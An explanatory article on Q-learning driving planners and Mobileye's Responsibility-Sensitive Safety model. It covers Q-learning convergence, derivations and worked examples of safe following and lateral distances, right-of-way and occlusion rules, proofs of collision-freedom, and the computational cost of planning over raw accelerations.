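# Q-learning planners for autonomous vehicles and formal safety models: what can be proved

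## What a learned planner, a Q-function and a formal safety model are

The planner, or driving policy, is the component of an autonomous vehicle that decides what to do next, such as follow the car ahead, change lane or wait at a junction. Engineers can write its rules by hand or have a program learn them by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to prefer the actions that bring the most reward over time. Q-learning is one of the oldest and simplest reinforcement learning methods, but it does not guarantee that the finished planner will never steer into another car. Some designs therefore add a formal safety model, a fixed set of mathematical rules that determines which of the planner's commands the car may carry out.

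The best-known design of this sort comes from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, proposes both a safety model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and a planner that picks manoeuvres with a Q-function. Some of the terms below come from the paper's October 2018 revision.

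### Sensing, planning and acting

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide a robot's work into the three classic stages of sensing, planning and acting. Sensing produces a description of the scene, which covers where the other road users are, how fast they are moving and where the lanes run. Planning turns that description into a command, and acting converts the command into steering, throttle and brake. The paper concentrates on sensing and planning because control theory already handles acting well. RSS targets planning errors, such as pulling out even though the car has correctly detected a cyclist. Failing to detect the cyclist would be a sensing error.

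The car industry has standards for guarding against faults such as a frozen brake controller or a flipped bit in a memory chip, and calls this functional safety. But a car can also crash with every component working as designed, because the planner accepted a gap that was too small. The 2018 revision calls protection against this kind of failure nominal safety. The usual remedies for broken parts do little for it, since a backup computer running the same planner will accept the same gap. These terms are not used consistently. A year before proposing RSS, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, used "functional safety" for the safety of the driving decisions themselves.

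### States, rewards and the Q-function

In each round of reinforcement learning, the planner receives a state s, which for a car is the sensing system's description of the scene. It chooses an action a, such as braking gently, then receives a reward r, and the world moves to a new state s′. The reward is a number that the designer has defined, perhaps positive for progress and negative for harsh braking. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The aim is to find the policy that yields the most total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward n steps in the future is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value.

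A Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the total discounted reward a planner can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. A planner that had the Q-function of the best possible policy could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value, without searching through possible futures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues regarded this in 2016 as the key advantage of the approach, because one number summarizes the effect of a present action on the entire future. The planner's actions would be optimal only for the reward the designer specified, which may not capture safe driving.

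### Q-learning

The planner has to estimate this function from experience. Chris Watkins found a way to do this in the late 1980s, while working at Philips Research Laboratories in England. In *Turing Award 2025*, a web page of recollections, he describes reading a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming, a family of methods that compute the best policy when all the probabilities are known. He wondered whether a small animal living inside such a process could learn the best policy without knowing the structure of the process. One-step Q-learning was the simplest answer he found, and he included it in the doctoral thesis he submitted in May 1989.

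After each step the planner adjusts its estimate for the state it was in and the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way toward the new one.

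Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry and the left lane is free. Its planner currently estimates a value of 4.1 for staying in lane and 4.0 for overtaking. It overtakes anyway to gather experience, and receives a reward of −1 for the discomfort of the lane change. In the new state, the best available action has a value of 8. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the new estimate for overtaking is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. This is 2.2 higher than the old estimate, so Q(s, overtake) rises by 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22, to 4.22. Overtaking now ranks above staying in lane, so the planner will choose it the next time it reaches this state.

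Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student, had noticed that the proof Watkins first sketched fell short of this. The conditions are demanding:

- Rewards are bounded, and the number of states and actions is finite.
- The planner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/(n+1) on the nth try satisfies this; the constant 0.1 of the example does not.
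- The estimates sit in a look-up table, with a separate entry for each state and action. With other representations, Watkins and Dayan warn, Q-learning may not converge correctly.

No such table exists for a road, because positions and speeds vary continuously and the number of nearby cars changes. A driving planner therefore has to approximate Q, typically with a neural network, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. Even a perfect Q-function would be a poor guarantee of safety, because its values are averages. If one overtaking manoeuvre in a million ends in a crash, and the designer scores a crash at −1,000, the possibility of a crash lowers the value of overtaking by only 0.001, far less than the 0.1 difference between the two actions in the example.

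### Other drivers and the Markov assumption

The convergence proof also assumes that the world is Markov, meaning that the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, and nothing earlier adds any information. Traffic fits this assumption poorly. In 2016 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accepted it for the motion of the autonomous car itself, but doubted it for the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists around it. For example, two cars in the next lane might have identical positions and speeds, but one driver has spent the last ten seconds edging towards the line while the other has held a steady course. A state that records only positions and speeds treats the two cars as the same, though the first is much more likely to cut in. Adding some history to the state helps, but sensors still can't measure a driver's intentions and attention.

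Other drivers also respond to the planner. If a car learns to merge more assertively, others may brake sooner or close the gap to keep it out. Either way, the probabilities change while the planner is still learning them.

Several extensions of the theory try to cope with this. Partially observed models assume that a Markov state exists but that the planner has only incomplete information about it. Stochastic games treat other road users as players with their own policies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought that these, too, could yield impractical algorithms. They instead trained their 2016 planner by policy gradient, which adjusts the policy's parameters directly to increase total reward, and showed that this method needs no Markov assumption. A little surprisingly, a year later they put a Q-function at the centre of their design. It was defined over semantic actions, which are manoeuvres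 described by their goal, such as following a particular car. Their safety argument does not depend on that choice. It sets limits on what other drivers may do and assigns no probabilities to their behaviour.

### A formal safety model

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of acceptable behaviour, precise enough that every drive either meets it or fails it. "Drive carefully" is too vague to qualify. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to RSS from the viewpoint of logic and software science, describes the model more as a way of breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions than as a technique for driving safely.

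Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye wanted a formal safety model for commercial as well as technical reasons. They feared a "winter of autonomous driving", in which the field would stall because nobody had agreed what safety a self-driving car must demonstrate and because the designs cost too much to build in the millions. They also rejected test mileage as the main evidence of safety, since they estimated it would take billions of miles after every software update.

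The RSS paper shows that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others ahead, behind and on both sides, cannot stop a neighbour from swerving into it. Forbidding the car from ever being in that position would mean not driving it at all. RSS therefore requires that the car never cause a crash. If a car brakes suddenly and the one behind runs into it, the driver behind is normally responsible, for having followed too closely. RSS extends this kind of judgement to other situations and expresses it in formulas. The first version of the paper uses the term "blame", which a later version changes to "responsibility".

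A car that satisfies RSS perfectly can still be in a fatal crash if someone else breaks the rules. The theorem also protects people only as well as its definition of "cause" matches what they would accept.

Mobileye summarises the definition on its website as five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, give right of way and do not take it, be cautious where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The formal version of the first rule, for instance, is a minimum gap computed from the two cars' speeds, a response time and limits on acceleration and braking.

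The paper sets three aims for such a model. It should be sound, meaning that when it clears the autonomous car of responsibility, ordinary human judgement agrees. (Logicians use "sound" differently, for a method that never certifies something false.) In doubtful cases the model may hold the car responsible, which requires some extra caution from the car. The model should also be useful, so that a car can obey it while traffic flows normally. Either aim is trivial to meet alone, because a model that always blamed the autonomous car would be sound but useless, and one that never blamed it would permit any driving. The third aim is that the model be efficiently verifiable, so that engineers can establish that a planner complies without an impossible amount of computation. This is difficult because a harmless-looking action can lead to a disaster much later. The paper's main theorem addresses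 the difficulty by showing that constraints on the short-term future are enough to ensure compliance in the long term.

Any such theorem rests on worst-case assumptions. RSS assumes that the car in front may brake at any moment, but no harder than a stated maximum, and the rules have to work even at that maximum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe these limits as bounds on the behaviour one can reasonably expect of road users, not necessarily physical limits, and want regulators to help set the values. A proof is a chain of deductions showing that the specification holds in every situation the assumptions permit, including the infinitely many that no test drive will reach. If a driver exceeds the limits, the proof no longer applies.

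*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) states that a full safety theorem would need to establish both that vehicles do not collide if they follow the RSS rules and that vehicles do follow them. RSS proofs establish only the first and assume the second. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may be false, but adds that a suitable safety architecture can enforce compliance.

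### Three meanings of "verified"

A claim that someone has "verified" a self-driving system can mean quite different things, because the argument has separate parts. The most abstract claim is about the rules alone, that they are consistent with one another and that vehicles following them do not collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a result of this kind. It writes the RSS rules as small programs that combine discrete decisions with differential equations for the cars' motion, and proves that every run starting from the stated conditions stays safe. The programs have one slot for free driving and another for the proper response, which is the braking that RSS requires once a gap has become unsafe. The proof involves no learned planner and does not depend on whether any real car uses the rules.

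A stronger claim is that the car enforces the rules on whatever planner it has. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the simplex architecture, which consists of a planner, a decision module and a much simpler controller. The planner drives as long as the RSS condition holds. When the condition fails, the decision module hands control to the simpler controller, which carries out the proper response. The module returns control to the planner once the condition holds again with some margin. The proof assumes nothing about how the planner works, which is convenient for anyone who wants to use a neural network. But the proof would also hold for a planner that issued commands at random, so evidence that the check works doesn't show that Q-learning has produced a careful driver.

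Proving what a trained network will do requires examining the network itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews the methods and gives the example of a robot that has an obstacle directly ahead and can go forward, left or right. The property to prove is that the network never selects "forward" for any sensor reading within a small distance of the expected one. This is called a step-wise property because it concerns a single decision. Verifying it is NP-hard, and the computation that exact methods need can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A network can also satisfy the property at every step and still end in a collision, as small errors accumulate over a long drive. Ruling that out takes a multi-step analysis, which covers the network together with a model of how the world responds. Marzari and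 colleagues report that the computation needed to model those responses severely limits how far such analyses scale. The RSS theorem of 2017 avoids this difficulty because it does not cover what the network has learned.

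## Writing down safe distances and required responses

To build RSS into a car, an engineer needs a test for whether the current distances are safe and a statement of what each road user must do when they are not. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* treats every rule of the model as such a pair. The test may use only quantities the car can evaluate now, such as positions and speeds. If the scene passes the test, the response must avoid a collision when the car begins it at that moment, so the car can use current quantities to check whether it can avoid a future collision.

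Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build these pairs from the model's five common-sense rules, which cover following distance, reckless cutting in, right of way ("given, not taken"), limited visibility and avoidable crashes. Some of these rules are much harder to express mathematically than others. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), which studies RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, omits the rules on visibility and crash avoidance as too vague to formalize. The RSS paper does define both, but it doesn't set values for the speed limits in its visibility rule.

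### The safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another on a single-lane road and neither ever reverses. The rear car can't predict what the driver ahead will do, so the gap between them is safe if they would not collide even in the worst case the assumptions allow. In that case, the front car brakes at a_max,brake. The rear car accelerates at a_max,accel during its response time ρ, then brakes at a_min,brake until it stops.

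The symbol a_min,brake stands for the gentlest braking with which the rear car may respond. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* treats it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a review of the model's physics, treat it as the least braking that the car's brakes can deliver. The algebra is the same either way, but the guarantee holds only if the car can brake that hard.

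With v_r for the speed of the rear car and v_f for that of the front car, the derivation runs as follows:

1. During the response time the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ a_max,accel.
2. Braking from that speed to a stop takes a further (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake).
3. Meanwhile the front car travels v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) before it stops.
4. The rear car has to stop behind the front car, so the initial gap must make up the difference between the two stopping distances.

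This gives the formula

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)²/(2 a_min,brake) − v_f²/(2 a_max,brake)}

For example, let both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_max,accel = 3 m/s², a_min,brake = 6 m/s² and a_max,brake = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15 + 0.375 m during the response time and reaches 31.5 m/s. It needs another 82.69 m to stop, while the front car needs 56.25 m. The safe distance is 15 + 0.375 + 82.69 − 56.25 = 41.8 m, or about 1.4 seconds of driving at 30 m/s.

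The safe distance depends heavily on the front car's speed. It would be 21.5 m if the front car were doing 35 m/s, and 98.1 m if it were standing still. The formula also gives 98.1 m if a_max,brake is infinite, because the front car's stopping distance is zero in both cases. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this extreme to explain why RSS has to limit the front car's braking, since traffic could not flow normally if every driver kept such distances.

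Comparing only the stopping points could miss a collision while both cars are still moving. The proof of the formula excludes this by assuming that the front car brakes harder than the rear car (a_min,brake < a_max,brake). If the rear car starts out slower, the gap may grow at first. Once the speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. The initial gap only has to be above zero, which is why the formula includes max{0, …}.

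That assumption can fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher a_min,brake for robotic cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. Koopman and colleagues examined the case where the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² half a second later, without accelerating in between. The bracket comes to 10 + 25 − 50 = −15 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. Yet the rear car closes in by 1 m before slowing to the front car's speed. If the gap were less than 1 m, it would crash, even though its calculated stopping point is 15 m behind the other car's. Koopman and colleagues correct the formula by also computing how far the rear car closes in during the manoeuvre and taking the larger of the two distances. The 41.8 m example needs no correction, because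 its rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and its front car at 8 m/s².

### Dangerous situations and proper responses

In RSS, a situation is dangerous whenever the distance is not safe. Two cars 40 m apart in the example above are in a dangerous situation in this technical sense, though neither driver would feel alarmed. The danger threshold is the moment the current dangerous situation began, and the response time starts then.

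The proper response for two cars driving in the same direction consists of these limits:

- For the first ρ seconds after the danger threshold, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a_max,accel.
- After that, it must brake at a_min,brake or harder until the distance is safe again. If it comes to a stop first, it must not set off while the situation is still dangerous.
- The front car must not brake harder than a_max,brake. These limits do not require it to speed up or make room.

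A road user who breaks these limits is responsible for a crash that follows. Suppose that, in the example, the gap has just shrunk to 41.8 m when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². It stops after 3.75 seconds. The rear car accelerates for half a second, brakes for 5.25 seconds and stops just touching the front car, so any larger gap would leave some room. Usually the response is much shorter, since it ends as soon as the distance is safe again. But 6 m/s² is hard braking, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* acknowledges that proper responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel use. A good planner therefore keeps enough extra distance that it seldom needs them.

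Real brakes do not produce a constant deceleration from the first instant, so *Vision Zero* (2019) generalizes the definition by giving each car a braking profile, a curve of speed against time that ends at zero. A distance is safe if the two cars, each following its own profile, would stop without colliding. Once the distance is unsafe, the front car's speed must stay at or above its curve, and the rear car's speed must stay at or below its own.

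Cars driving towards each other need a different rule, because neither is behind the other. Both must brake, and the one going the wrong way must brake harder. The safe distance is the sum of the two stopping distances, each with its own response time. If both cars travel at 15 m/s, and the wrong-way car brakes at 6 m/s² and the other at 3 m/s², the safe distance is 83.8 m. The same rule covers a stationary car that suddenly reverses into a parking space. The car behind may hit it from the rear, but the driver who reversed can be at fault.

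### Why a compliant car never hits the car in front

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds properly will never hit the car ahead. They divide the drive into stretches that begin and end in a non-dangerous situation, and show that no stretch can contain a collision.

1. The rear car starts from rest. It may not set off in a dangerous situation, so its drive begins with a safe gap.
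2. No collision can happen while the gap stays safe, because the cars would have to pass through an unsafe gap before they touched.
3. Suppose the gap becomes unsafe at time t_b. It was safe immediately before, so at t_b it is just at the limit. By the definition of the safe distance, this is enough room for the rear car to accelerate for ρ seconds, brake at a_min,brake and stop in time, even if the front car brakes at a_max,brake throughout. The proper response keeps the rear car at least as slow as this at every moment, so it can't hit the front car while it is responding.
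4. If the gap becomes safe again, the argument returns to step 2, and any later danger threshold brings a full new response time. If the rear car stops first, it waits for a safe gap and the argument returns to step 1.

Every stretch ends in the condition that the next one needs, so the proof covers a drive of any length. Nobody needs to predict traffic beyond a single emergency stop, which takes less than six seconds in the example. This is how RSS avoids the problem of harmless-looking actions that lead to a crash much later. *Slow Down, Move Over* contains a machine-checked version of the result, based on the same comparison of stopping points.

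Step 3 fails if the front car brakes harder than its limit. At 9 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 50 m, and a rear car that began 41.8 m behind can travel 6.25 m too far. Step 3 also requires any decrease in the gap to be continuous, but a car entering from the next lane, as often happens on a motorway, can shorten it instantly.

### One pair of cars at a time

A car can meet the demands that several nearby vehicles place on it at the same time. Suppose a car is between two others, both distances are unsafe, and the response time is over. The middle car must brake at 6 m/s² or harder because of the car in front, but no harder than 8 m/s² because of the car behind, so any rate from 6 to 8 m/s² meets both demands. More cars ahead would add more upper limits on its acceleration, and it would obey them all by obeying the lowest.

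Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shape calculation, in which the car checks itself against each other road user separately. This works only because they chose duties that do not conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind, a car that was also too close to the one ahead would have to accelerate and brake at the same time. To resolve such conflicts, it would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation, and the inductive proof would no longer work. The drawback is that these basic duties never require a driver in front to help the one behind. A separate duty of evasive action can require it, but only once the driver behind has failed to respond properly.

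The method can be implemented directly in software. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, the documentation of an open-source RSS library, describes a loop over all the objects around the car. The library checks each object separately, then keeps the most severe response in each of three directions: lengthwise, left and right. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of objects.

### Sideways distances and cut-ins

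On a road with several lanes, RSS splits every position and speed into a longitudinal part, along the lane, and a lateral part, across it. Roads bend and change width, so the paper first converts positions into a coordinate system that follows the lane. It measures lateral position as a fraction of the lane's width, so a car that stays at the edge of a widening lane does not count as moving sideways.

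The conversion can make a constant sideways acceleration appear to change abruptly when a car moves between lanes of different widths. In Intel's example, an acceleration of 1 m/s² is 0.25 lane widths per second squared in a 4 m lane but 0.5 in a 2 m lane, so formulas for constant acceleration no longer apply when a car crosses from one to the other. The library avoids this by merging all the lanes relevant to a pair of vehicles into one area. Where lane widths vary or the road bends, it uses the worst-case positions, which can make the car more cautious than the original formulas would.

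The safe lateral distance follows the same reasoning as the longitudinal one. Each car may accelerate towards the other during its response time, and then brakes sideways until its lateral speed is zero. If a car already moves towards the other at lateral speed v, the distance it can cover is

v ρ + ½ a_lat ρ² + (v + ρ a_lat)²/(2 b_lat)

where a_lat is the greatest lateral acceleration and b_lat the least lateral braking. The safe distance is the sum of this quantity for the two cars plus a small margin μ.

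Intel's *Parameter Discussion* suggests a_lat = 0.2 m/s², b_lat = 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 10 cm, with a response time of 1 second for the autonomous car and 2 seconds for everyone else. If neither car is moving sideways, the autonomous car could drift 0.125 m and the other 0.5 m, so the safe distance is about 0.73 m. Two cars 2 m wide, each in the middle of adjacent 3 m lanes, are 1 m apart and can pass safely. If the other car drifts towards the autonomous one at 0.5 m/s, the safe distance rises to 2.1 m, so a 1 m gap is no longer enough.

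No driver holds a perfectly straight line, so RSS ignores small wobbles. A car counts as having lateral speed only if it moves μ/2 to one side without first returning to its original lateral position.

Two cars can collide only if they are close on both axes, so the situation is dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both unsafe. The danger threshold is the moment when the second of these distances becomes unsafe, and the response applies to that axis. Cars side by side on a motorway are always at an unsafe longitudinal distance. If they drift towards each other, the lateral distance becomes unsafe last, so the proper response is to stop moving sideways. When one car closes on another in the same lane, the longitudinal distance becomes unsafe last, so the rear car must brake. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving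 Services* (2026) still uses this scheme.

The definition also specifies what "recklessly" means in the rule on cutting in. Suppose the autonomous car is travelling at 30 m/s, and another car moves into its lane 25 m ahead at the same speed. This is less than the safe longitudinal distance of 41.8 m, so the situation becomes dangerous as soon as the lateral distance is also unsafe. The car cutting in must then stop moving sideways, and it is responsible if it carries on and causes a crash. If it were travelling at 35 m/s, the manoeuvre would be legitimate, because the safe distance behind it would be only 21.5 m. The autonomous car would then have to keep a safe distance from it.

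### Right of way

At a junction the routes cross at an angle, and it is no longer obvious which car is in front. A car coming out of a side road moves fast sideways as seen from the main road. Under the rules so far, drivers on the main road would have to slow down for every such car. RSS therefore assigns priorities to routes, and treats the longitudinal distance between two cars on crossing routes as safe in any of three cases:

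- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route, even if it first accelerates for its whole response time. If the distance then becomes unsafe, this car must brake and the other may drive on.
- One car is ahead of the other, and the second could stay behind it if it braked hard. The second car must brake if the distance becomes unsafe.
- The cars cannot reach any shared point at the same time, whatever they do within their limits. If this ceases to hold, both must brake.

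With the braking and response values of the 41.8 m example, a car approaching from a side road at 10 m/s needs 16.4 m to stop. Drivers on the main road have no reason to slow down for it until it is within 16.4 m of that road.

Traffic lights fit into the same scheme, since a green light only gives a route priority. Suppose a car is stranded in the middle of a junction and its light has turned red. A driver who approaches on green with enough room to stop must do so, because the stranded car is ahead. In the model, "given, not taken" means that priority can decide which of two approaching cars has to yield, but does not permit a driver to hit a car that is already there.

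If neither car is yet on the other's route, RSS treats the one closer to the crossing as the car in front. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) points out that this ordering can lead to deadlock at a junction without signals, for example when four cars are equally far away. The cars don't crash, but the rule doesn't determine which goes first. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider only whether near-ties are safe, and argue that they are because the ordering matters only while the cars are safely apart.

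RSS needs another version for car parks and other places without lanes. This version compares whole future paths and assumes that a braking car keeps roughly to the arc it is already on. The required response still depends only on the car's own path, not on the other vehicle's position, so the responses required for several nearby vehicles remain compatible.

RSS applies the same rules to pedestrians, with different numbers. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and 2 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, so a car must be able to stop at least 50 cm from the person. For someone running at 10 km/h, they put the distance at roughly 15 m, although the same formula and values give only about 5 m. On fast roads with a pavement, cars have priority and may assume that pedestrians will stay off the road. If someone steps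 out, the car must stop if it still has room to do so; otherwise, RSS does not hold it responsible.

### Evasive manoeuvres

The duties so far would let a car continue towards a crash that it could easily avoid. Suppose a neighbouring car drifts into the autonomous car's lane and fails to stop its sideways movement as required. The autonomous car's only basic duty is not to move towards the other car. To satisfy the rule about avoiding crashes, RSS also requires the car to take evasive action, such as braking or moving away, when the other road user has failed to respond properly and a legal manoeuvre exists.

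To find an evasive manoeuvre, the car predicts that the other road user will keep its present acceleration, or stop if it is slowing down. The manoeuvre must avoid a collision with that road user and end in a situation that is no longer dangerous. It must also begin within the limits the car has to observe towards everyone else nearby, and the car may never brake harder than a_max,brake. These conditions are meant to stop the car from avoiding one crash by causing another, for instance with the car behind.

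The duty to take evasive action gives much weaker protection than the rule on following distance. The calculation uses one simple prediction of what the other driver will do, not the worst case, so a car may choose a sensible manoeuvre and still crash if the other driver does something else. There is no proof that evasive action will succeed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim only that adding this duty does not invalidate the earlier proof.

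It is also harder to implement. The library that Intel describes omits evasive manoeuvres because it has neither the prediction nor a record of free space to drive in. The omission matters most at junctions. If a driver ignores a stop sign, the basic rules do not require the car with priority to brake. In Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019), however, an autonomous car must respond even when it formally has right of way. The library allows the planner to brake or swerve within set limits but does not require it to.

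### Hidden road users

A car can respond only to road users it can detect, and "I couldn't see him" is a common excuse after an accident. But if cars had to assume that something might come out of every hidden place at any speed, traffic would stop. A car could never leave a side road beside a building, because a fast enough vehicle might always be approaching, hidden behind the building.

RSS takes a middle course. The car must assume that any hidden position may contain a road user moving at any speed, unless this would amount to an unreasonable situation. There are two kinds:

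- The hidden road user would have to be moving faster or slower than limits set for that place. The limits depend on the map, on who has priority and possibly on other conditions.
- The situation could never have arisen if the road users in it had always responded properly to each other.

*Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users* (Gassmann, 2022) gives the example of a driver passing a parked bus, who may assume that nobody behind it will change into the lane exceedingly fast. A car must also avoid creating an unreasonable situation for road users who can't see it. Once a hidden road user comes into view, the ordinary rules apply.

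The speed limits largely determine how the car drives. Mobileye considers it unreasonable to expect pedestrians to jump out on a main road, but reasonable near a school. With the braking and response values of the earlier example, a car needs 27 m to stop from 50 km/h and 3.3 m from 10 km/h. If a child could step out from behind a parked car a few metres ahead, only 10 km/h is slow enough. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) similarly finds that RSS may require less than 10 km/h near hidden areas, before any pedestrian has appeared. It also objects that RSS is designed mainly to exclude responsibility, rather than to show that no unreasonable risk remains. The objection seems fair, because an optimistic assumption about pedestrians lets the car drive faster and moves the responsibility for a crash to the child without making the crash less likely.

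Much therefore depends on who sets the assumptions. In May, the engineering association IEEE (2026) extended its standard on assumptions about other road users to cover more scenarios and types of road users.

### What follows if everyone complies

If all road users respond properly, no collisions can occur. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia". They prove it first for a multi-lane road where everyone can see everyone else, by applying the inductive argument to each pair of cars. When both cars respond properly, they avoid a collision until either the distance is safe again or they are no longer approaching each other along one of the axes. A car's duties towards different neighbours do not conflict, so it can fulfil all of them at once.

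The proof then shows that if everyone follows the rule on hidden road users, they all behave as if nobody were hidden. This step is again an induction, now on the distance between two road users. In the base case they are 10 cm apart and must be able to see each other. Suppose the claim holds for all pairs closer than some distance d, and take two road users at distance d with a third blocking the view between them. The third is closer to both and responds properly to each. Neither of the two can therefore dismiss the other's presence as an unreasonable situation, so each has to allow for it. The printed proof is brief and considers only views blocked by another road user. To cover views blocked by a building or a fence, one has to add that compliant drivers keep within the speeds that others assume of them.

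Not everyone on public roads follows the rules. RSS implies that if two road users collide when nothing blocks the view, at least one of them failed to respond properly and is responsible. This does not always hold when the view is blocked.

Suppose three cars are in the same lane and the first has stopped. The second approaches it at 30 m/s, and the third follows at the same speed and at the safe distance of 41.8 m. The second car swerves into the next lane at the last moment, revealing the stationary car 50 m ahead of the third. The third car needs half a second to respond and covers 15 m in that time, even without accelerating. If it then brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the stationary car at about 22 m/s, or 79 km/h. It cannot swerve to avoid the collision because there is a car beside it.

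RSS does not hold the third driver responsible. He was entitled to assume that the second car was responding properly to whatever was in front of it. If it had been, it would have braked, and he could have stopped behind it. The driver of the stationary car did nothing wrong either. The second driver broke the rules, but his car did not touch either of the others, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues find it unclear whether one can blame him for their crash.

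They considered closing the gap by requiring drivers to assume that a stationary car may be hidden behind the one in front. Even with strong brakes (10 m/s²) and no allowance for response time, a car at 30 m/s would then have to stay 45 m behind the next, which they think is more than drivers keep on a busy motorway. With the values used here, the distance would be 98.1 m. They chose to let traffic flow and accepted that, under RSS, sometimes none of those who collide will be responsible.

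## Building a planner from a Q-function over driving manoeuvres

The RSS rules leave the planner to choose which lane to take, when to overtake and how fast to drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a planner that makes these choices on hardware cheap enough for millions of cars. To simplify the problem, they assume at this stage that the sensing system describes the scene perfectly.

The planner in the 2017 paper picks the action with the highest Q(s, a), so the main design question is what should count as an action. The paper first considers the obvious candidate, a raw command that sets lateral and longitudinal acceleration for the next fraction of a second, and explains why it doesn't work.

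### The cost of planning with accelerations

Suppose, unrealistically, that the current state and action determine the next state exactly, so that the planner can calculate where any sequence of actions leads. The value of action a in state s is then the most reward the car can collect if it begins with a:

Q(s, a) = max [ r(s_t, a_t) + r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + r(s_{t+T}, a_{t+T}) ], with s_t = s and a_t = a

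The maximum is over all choices of the later actions a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+T}, where T is the planning horizon. The brute-force method tries every sequence. With 10 lateral and 10 longitudinal accelerations, there are 100 choices per step and 100^T sequences. At ten decisions a second, looking one second ahead means T = 10, which gives 100^10 = 10^20 sequences. A computer that scored a million sequences a second would need about three million years to try them all.

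Shortening the horizon makes the search computationally feasible, but the search may then end before an action achieves its purpose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car 200 m before a motorway exit it has to take. At 30 m/s, the exit is almost seven seconds away, so a one-second search can't determine whether the car's first movement will eventually bring it into the exit lane.

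Another method is to calculate the values in advance and store them in a table. Dynamic programming does this in time proportional to T times the number of actions times the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of cars. Each nearby car has a position, a speed and an acceleration in two directions, which makes six quantities. With only ten values for each quantity, one car has 10^6 possible states and k cars have 10^(6k). For two cars and 100 actions, the table would hold 10^14 values, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Eight cars would have 10^48 states. Ten values per quantity is also very coarse. If the grid covered 200 m of road, each cell would be 20 m long, about half the safe distance of 41.8 m in the earlier example.

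A neural network needs little memory and produces a value quickly. By 2017 researchers had used one to approximate Q for Atari video games. But nobody knows in advance whether a given network can approximate the driving Q-function well, or whether training will find that approximation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw few successes on problems with many interacting agents. They also worried about the Markov assumption but considered another obstacle more severe.

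### Why short time steps hide the right action

In the earlier example of a car 200 m before its exit on an empty road, the best action is to start moving right. But if the car goes straight for another 0.1 seconds, it can start moving right at the next step and lose almost nothing. The Q-value of going straight assumes the best behaviour afterwards, so the two actions have nearly the same value.

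As an invented example, suppose the car earns a reward of 1 for each second it spends in the exit lane during the next ten seconds, and a lane change takes three seconds. Starting now is worth 7, and starting one 0.1-second step later is worth 6.9. If each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the planner will rank the two actions wrongly about 44% of the time. It would have to average about 200 independent estimates of each action for the difference to be twice its standard error. Deciding twice as often would halve the difference and require four times as many estimates.

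The difference between the actions' values is small compared with the noise from imperfect measurements of the scene and from the approximation of Q. This low signal-to-noise ratio makes learning extremely slow, especially with the randomized methods used to train neural networks. Changing the type of network doesn't remove the problem, because the small difference follows from the definition of Q.

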